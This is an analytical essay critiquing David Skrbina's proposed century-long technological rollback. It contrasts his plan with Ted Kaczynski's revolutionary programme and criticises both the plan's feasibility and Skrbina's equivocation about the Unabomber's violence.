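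Cutting the population from 8 billion to 400 million in a century means dividing it by 20. At a steady pace, it would shrink by about 3% a year and halve every 23 years. It would have to fall by about 240 million in the first year. Only about 62 million people now die each year, so the population could not fall that fast even if nobody had a baby.

A gentler plan would let most of the decline come later, as older people died and fewer children replaced them. If women everywhere immediately began having as few children as women in South Korea did in 2024, about 0.75 each, then by a rough calculation about a billion people would still be alive after a century. Most of them would be over 40, in a society that needed strong young people to work the fields.

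With better crops and modern knowledge, medieval tools might support more than 400 million people. The world had about a billion people in 1800, when most farming still relied on muscle power. But even to fall to a billion within a century, the population would have to shrink by about 2% a year. Factory-made nitrogen fertiliser alone now feeds roughly half the world, so removing modern technology faster than the population fell would cause famine. Without a plan for births and food, Skrbina has no grounds for calling a century-long rollback "relatively humane".

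### Rivals and enforcement

Hsu told Skrbina that any society that gave up technology while its competitors kept it would probably be finished. He ranked China as the most eager to develop new technology, followed by the United States and then Europe. Washington called the plan "unilateral economic disarmament". Skrbina replied that countries could protect their economies with laws and trade barriers, and that countries that kept developing technology would suffer psychological stress and disasters of their own. They might, but a country with serious social problems can still win a war.

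Japan offers a partial test of whether a country can give up a weapon. Its rulers restricted the making of firearms in the seventeenth century, and the country remained largely at peace for more than two hundred years. But Japan was an island with a strong central government and almost no contact with its rivals. In 1853 American warships arrived with better weapons, and Japan soon had to open its ports on foreign terms.

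Skrbina answers that everyone would disarm together. Hsu asked what would happen if the world had given up its satellites and a small group in North Korea remembered how to build missiles. Skrbina repeated that countries could verify each step. They could keep the satellites until last, but they would eventually have to give those up too, and then nobody could watch for cheating.

Nuclear disarmament is also a discouraging model. Inspectors under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, stopped their visits in 2020 and had not resumed them when the treaty expired in February 2026. A rollback would be harder to inspect, because inspectors would have to look for engines, generators and laboratories everywhere instead of counting missiles and warheads at known bases.

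### Whether people would rebuild

Washington said that even a successful rollback might not last, because people would remember what they had given up. Skrbina answered that rebuilding "would not happen", because the easily reached coal and oil are gone. He added that within a few decades, extracting fossil fuels would take more energy than they yield.

Researchers measure this with energy return on investment, the energy obtained divided by the energy used to obtain it. A fuel with a return below 1 is no longer worth extracting for energy. Paul Brockway and colleagues estimated in Nature Energy in 2019 that fossil fuels return about 30 as they leave the ground, but only about 6, and falling, once companies have turned them into petrol or electricity. Louis Delannoy and colleagues calculated in 2021 that producing oil and similar liquids took about 15% of the energy they yielded, and would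 take half by 2050. Skrbina is right that returns are declining, but even that forecast leaves a return of 2 in 2050. Coal is also far more plentiful than oil, and most American coal still comes from surface mines.

Skrbina's argument about fuel shortages also conflicts with his timetable, because the sooner a rollback succeeds, the more coal and oil remain in the ground for anyone who wants to rebuild. Shortages would prevent rebuilding only if people burned most of these fuels first, which would make climate change much worse. Hsu also noted that people could grow trees and fuel blast furnaces with the wood, as the Chinese did long ago.

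A better argument for Skrbina is that societies lose skills. Kaczynski made it in the passage of his manifesto headed *Two Kinds Of Technology*. He wrote that industry needs tools to make tools, so rebuilding it after a generation or so without it would take centuries. In *Technological progress and regress in pre-industrial times*, Aiyar, Dalgaard and Moav (2008) offer an economic explanation of such losses. A fall in population or productivity makes some techniques unprofitable, so people neglect them and do not pass them on.

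That would slow any rebuilding, but it is also a problem for Skrbina, who wants the new society to have "the whole history to learn from". A library that preserved germ theory for midwives would probably also preserve knowledge of the steam engine.

Hsu concluded that a lasting rollback would need a strongly enforced ban on innovation, and perhaps violence against groups that broke it. "Conceivably," Skrbina replied. He thought rebuilding would take centuries in any case, and that people then would have to decide what to do. He was concerned with getting through the next 50 years.

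## How Skrbina's position differs from Kaczynski's revolution

Kaczynski also wanted modern technology gone, but he did not believe anyone could manage its withdrawal. In the foreword to *Technological Slavery*, he argued that continued technological progress is certain to end in disaster. The disaster might be physical, such as an environmental collapse, or people might survive in a "degraded and servile condition". He thought only the collapse of technological civilisation could prevent this. He admitted the collapse would also be a disaster, but argued that the sooner it came, the smaller it would be.

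Kaczynski therefore called for a revolutionary movement whose only goal was to end technological civilisation. The movement would not design the society that followed. He kept this goal in his book *Anti-Tech Revolution: Why and How* (2016), where he argued at greater length that no society can steer its own development.

### The two programmes compared

| | Kaczynski | Skrbina |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Nobody can control the development of technology | People keep some control over it |
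| Goal | Collapse of the system | Planned withdrawal |
| Speed | As soon as possible | About a century |
| Means | Revolution by a committed minority, with violence not ruled out | International agreement, inspections and penalties |
| Deaths | Accepts them as part of the lesser disaster | Wants to avoid them, but thinks a catastrophe will probably have to come first |
| End state | Whatever technology survives | Roughly the tools of 1200 |

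Both men expect many people to die, but Skrbina does not propose to cause the catastrophe that he thinks will change people's minds. Kaczynski wanted to bring about the collapse. In *Industrial Society and Its Future*, which he signed "FC" (1995), he wrote that a sudden breakdown would kill many people because the world can no longer feed itself without advanced technology. He thought that even a gradual breakdown would bring chaos and suffering, and that it was naive to expect an orderly phase-out.

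Skrbina and Kaczynski also admire different societies. Skrbina looks to Athens and the Renaissance, while Kaczynski argued in an August 2004 letter to him that pre-industrial farming civilisations were worse places to live than nomadic hunter-gatherer bands. Most people in them did dull work such as ploughing and threshing, often for a landlord, and they suffered more from famine and epidemics. Kaczynski warned that anyone who wanted to save the culture of pre-industrial civilisation would shrink from a complete breakdown and look for a compromise, which fairly describes what Skrbina later proposed.

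Even so, Kaczynski did not expect everyone to return to hunting and gathering. He thought hungry people would plant crops wherever the soil and climate allowed. Both programmes might therefore lead to much the same world, one of farmers using hand tools. But only Skrbina thinks people could choose that level of technology in advance and reach it safely.

### The letters on reform and revolution

*Technological Slavery* prints Kaczynski's side of the correspondence, so Skrbina's arguments appear mostly where Kaczynski quotes or answers them. Some of the strongest arguments for reform came from an unnamed colleague whose objections Skrbina passed on. The letters are therefore a better guide to what Skrbina put to Kaczynski than to what Skrbina himself believed at the time.

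The two academics argued that societies usually deal with a technical problem once it does enough harm, and settle on a compromise that most people find acceptable. Their examples were the end of slavery, the decline of political oppression, better sanitation, and the control of air and water pollution.

Kaczynski replied in November 2004 that slavery and political oppression had lasted for thousands of years, and that nobody could wait that long for an answer to modern technology. He added that wars and revolts had played a large part in ending both, so neither was a good example of peaceful reform. He conceded that the Netherlands and Sweden had become democracies peacefully. In his view, slavery declined mainly because industrial economies had more efficient ways of getting people to work.

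Historians dispute that last explanation. Seymour Drescher argued in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain's slave colonies were still thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. If he is right, a powerful country gave up a profitable practice partly for moral reasons, something Kaczynski thought could not happen. Kaczynski's point about time is harder to answer.

Kaczynski did not object to sanitation, since epidemics are bad for both people and the system. He thought reform succeeds only where the interests of the two coincide. When they conflict, he wrote, people lose, and he gave the example of a gravestone carver in his forties who had lost his trade to a laser-guided machine. The distinction is useful, but Kaczynski did not explain how to tell in advance which reforms the system could tolerate.

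In March 2005 he sent a list of 17 reasons why reform would fail. People rarely act on dangers that are decades away, for instance, and giving up your car does nothing for you if everybody else keeps driving. There are too many problems to solve one by one, and a change large enough to solve one of them would upset everything connected to it.

Kaczynski's "star exhibit" was nuclear weapons. He thought they should be the easiest problem for reformers, because the danger is obvious and the weapons have no ordinary benefits, yet more countries kept acquiring them. He wrote that there had been almost no progress towards eliminating them, despite large cuts since the 1980s. Still, the example is awkward for Skrbina, who models his rollback on nuclear disarmament.

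The colleague also wanted proof "virtually beyond doubt" before anyone called for a revolution. Kaczynski answered that nobody had applied this standard to fighting the Second World War. He thought the possible results of continued progress, including human extinction, were so much worse than a revolution that even 90% certainty was unnecessary. But his argument works only if a revolution would reduce the danger, and a collapse in a world with thousands of nuclear warheads might set off the catastrophe he wanted to prevent.

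Skrbina came closest to his later plan when he suggested that people should look for "optimum levels" of technology and social order. Kaczynski rejected the idea outright in January 2005. He compared the choice to a light switch, since people could only let the system continue or destroy it. If they destroyed it, he argued, technology would settle at a level nobody had chosen.

### Could anyone steer a rollback?

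Kaczynski based this answer on a theory of history he had set out for Skrbina in October 2004. He argued that large, lasting changes usually come from "objective" conditions rather than anyone's intentions. His example was the settlement of the Americas. Hunting bands lived in eastern Siberia, and a land bridge led to good land in Alaska, so some band was bound to cross eventually. Those who crossed wanted a new hunting ground and had no idea they were opening up two continents.

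Kaczynski also described a kind of natural selection among societies, in which those that put power and efficiency first tend to grow and the others must copy them or fall behind. In *Anti-Tech Revolution* he further argued that planners cannot predict how a complex society will respond to their actions over the long run, and that leaders disagree and compete with one another. Even an all-powerful and well-meaning ruler would eventually die and could not make later rulers keep to the plan.

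All this counts against Skrbina's rollback at least as much as against reform. Governments had to work out the effects of giving up only one additive when they removed lead from petrol, but for the rollback they would have to work out the effects of giving up fertiliser, engines and electricity, in the right order, while the population shrank. They would also have to keep to the plan for a century, or 25 US presidential elections.

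Kaczynski thought his own programme escaped the problem. He held that people can sometimes hasten a society's breakdown on purpose, even though they cannot build a new one to plan. Wrecking a society does take less foresight than building one. But he also claimed that an early collapse would do less harm than a late one, which is a long-range prediction about a complex society. If nobody can make such predictions, he had no good reason to trust his own.

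Skrbina's best reply is that the system is only semi-autonomous, so people have more control over it than Kaczynski allowed. But he used the word "semi-autonomous" on Manifold while summarising Kaczynski's argument, and in the same sentence he called the system "out of our control".

He could develop the reply by arguing that technology is easier to stop than to steer. Nobody can foresee what a new invention will do, but people already know a good deal about ploughs and watermills, so going back might need less foresight than going forward. But nobody has tried to support billions of people with those tools, so returning to them would be as unprecedented as any new invention.

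If people can partly control technology, they can also use that control for less than a full rollback, and Kaczynski came close to allowing this. He told Skrbina that war among Western European countries had become a losing strategy because the others would unite against any attacker, and he granted that the whole world might conceivably do the same. He thought this would be extremely hard, but a century-long rollback would need a worldwide consensus at least as strong. If Skrbina relies on partial control to save his plan, he can no longer say that reform is impossible.

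### Skrbina on the killings

In the 2010 introduction, Skrbina called Kaczynski's tactics "deplorable" and said that he did not endorse them and that the life sentence was right. But he also described how visitors and the Forest Service had closed in on Kaczynski's home in Montana, and called this a kind of war in which Kaczynski "began to defend himself". He dated the first bombing to a few years later, so by this he may have meant earlier acts near the cabin. Even so, a reader could easily take the bombings as part of that defence, though none of the three people Kaczynski killed had driven him from his land.

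In his 2015 reply to Campbell and Lipkin, Skrbina compared Kaczynski's bombings with an American helicopter attack near Jalalabad, Afghanistan, in October 2013. Local officials said the five dead were civilians, three of them children. Skrbina asked why people accept killing by an institution but not by an individual. He again called Kaczynski's actions deplorable ("deplorable though they may have been") and pointed out that they had brought the manifesto before the public. He wrote that people are appalled by Kaczynski "because he won".

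Skrbina was right to ask for consistency. If the helicopter crew killed civilians for no good reason, that was a grave wrong, and consistency means condemning both sets of killings. Skrbina instead wrote that the Afghan deaths achieved nothing, while Kaczynski's campaign made technology a public issue. That comes close to treating publicity as a point in favour of murder. His explanation of the public's horror is also implausible, since people were appalled by the bombings long before anyone had read the manifesto.

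By 2019 Skrbina rejected Kaczynski's violence more firmly but was also more open to arguments for it. He told Manifold that he had never condoned the crimes and did not support them, and he proposed a non-violent course. But he also granted that killing could in principle be justified on utilitarian grounds if it prevented enough harm, and he said it was an open question whether Kaczynski's acts were justified.

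Many philosophers would accept the general point, because few think that killing is always wrong. But this does not make it an open question whether Kaczynski's bombings were justified. The bombs killed and injured people and brought him publicity, but three decades later technology is far more powerful. In utilitarian terms, they did a great deal of harm without visibly reducing the danger he feared. Skrbina can consistently refuse to support the bombings while leaving open whether they were justified, but this is much weaker than saying that they were wrong.

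### Did Kaczynski's writings advocate violence?

Skrbina also claimed in 2019 that Kaczynski's writings never advocate violence. He had written in 2010 that *Technological Slavery* discusses violence only very indirectly.

The book makes this hard to defend. In the letter of January 2005, Kaczynski told Skrbina that he certainly did not believe a revolutionary movement must be non-violent. He said he had avoided the subject only to give the authorities no excuse to stop the correspondence. In the foreword, he wanted the new movement to take practical action without ruling out "the most extreme forms of action" in advance. The 2022 edition of the foreword omits those words, and Kaczynski asks only for practical action.

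Kaczynski's earlier writings are plainer about violence. In the manifesto, writing as FC, he said that an ordinary essay would have found few readers, and that to make a lasting impression "we've had to kill people". NCJRS (1996), a reference service of the US Justice Department, summarises his April 1995 letter to the New York Times as a rationale for bombings meant to destabilise the industrial system, spread anti-industrial ideas and encourage others who wanted that system destroyed.

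Kaczynski advocated violence in any ordinary sense, because he defended his own bombings as a way to encourage others. This is true even though the manifesto also says the revolution might not involve violence, and some passages explain past killings without calling for new ones.

### Moen and Ludlow

In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen rejected Kaczynski's conclusion that people should end industrialisation, "through terrorism if necessary", arguing that it depends on highly implausible philosophical premises. Skrbina can disown the terrorism, but he must still answer Moen's criticism because he shares much of Kaczynski's diagnosis, including the claim that industrial life is bad for people. For anyone worried about the effects of technology, Moen recommended proposals like those of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who studies threats to human survival.

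Moen and Skrbina agree that philosophers should read Kaczynski. Skrbina thinks Kaczynski has something to teach, while Moen fears that Kaczynski's ideas could inspire more killing if nobody points out the mistakes in them.

Peter Ludlow, who debated Skrbina at Rutgers University and in Austin, criticised the manifesto's reasoning more bluntly. In *What the Unabomber Got Wrong*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, he called the manifesto "a smorgasbord of critical reasoning fails" and suggested using it to teach beginners to spot fallacies. He argued that people are technological creatures, as beavers are, and that a beaver cannot be alienated from its dam. In his view, people feel alienated when companies stop them from opening up their devices and learning how they work. His remedy was hacking, in the sense of taking technology apart and putting it to new uses.

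Skrbina already accepts that people have always used tools, so the beaver example doesn't undermine his position. He could reply that a beaver understands its dam, while hardly anybody understands a whole telephone network. One reader of Ludlow's post similarly objected that complexity could alienate people even if every company published its designs. Another noted that most technology is closed to its users, so if closed technology alienates people, "the Unabomber was basically right". Ludlow's remedy may help people who like taking things apart, but it does little about nuclear weapons or climate change.

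### Skrbina and anti-technology extremism

Moen's worry about further violence has some basis. The white supremacist who murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022 quoted Kaczynski in his manifesto, according to *Ted Kaczynski, Anti-Technology Radicalism and Eco-Fascism* (2022), an analysis by ICCT, a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague. However, Kaczynski had told Skrbina in 2005 that racial conflict only distracts people from technology.

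Mauro Lubrano, a researcher at the University of Bath, treats anti-technology extremism in *Stop the Machines* (2025) as a combination of two beliefs: that nobody can reform the technological system, and that violence against it is acceptable. Skrbina holds the first belief but does not advocate the second. His plan depends on persuasion and treaties.

Skrbina's Anti-Tech Collective, known mainly for its podcast, also looks peaceful. It would probably have disappointed Kaczynski, who warned Skrbina in 2004 that a group cannot keep its members if it remains "a mere debating society".

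Skrbina does differ from Kaczynski over violence, but his arguments do not support that difference firmly. Someone who accepts that technology is heading for catastrophe and that reform is hopeless may reject Kaczynski's conclusion because a slow, peaceful rollback is available. If that person then decides that the rollback could never work, they lose their practical reason for avoiding violence. They would still have a moral reason, which is that people may not kill shopkeepers and office workers to advertise an idea, however important it is. Skrbina's position depends most on this moral reason, and although he wrote in 2015 that "life is precious", he weakened it by calling it an open question whether the bombings were justified.
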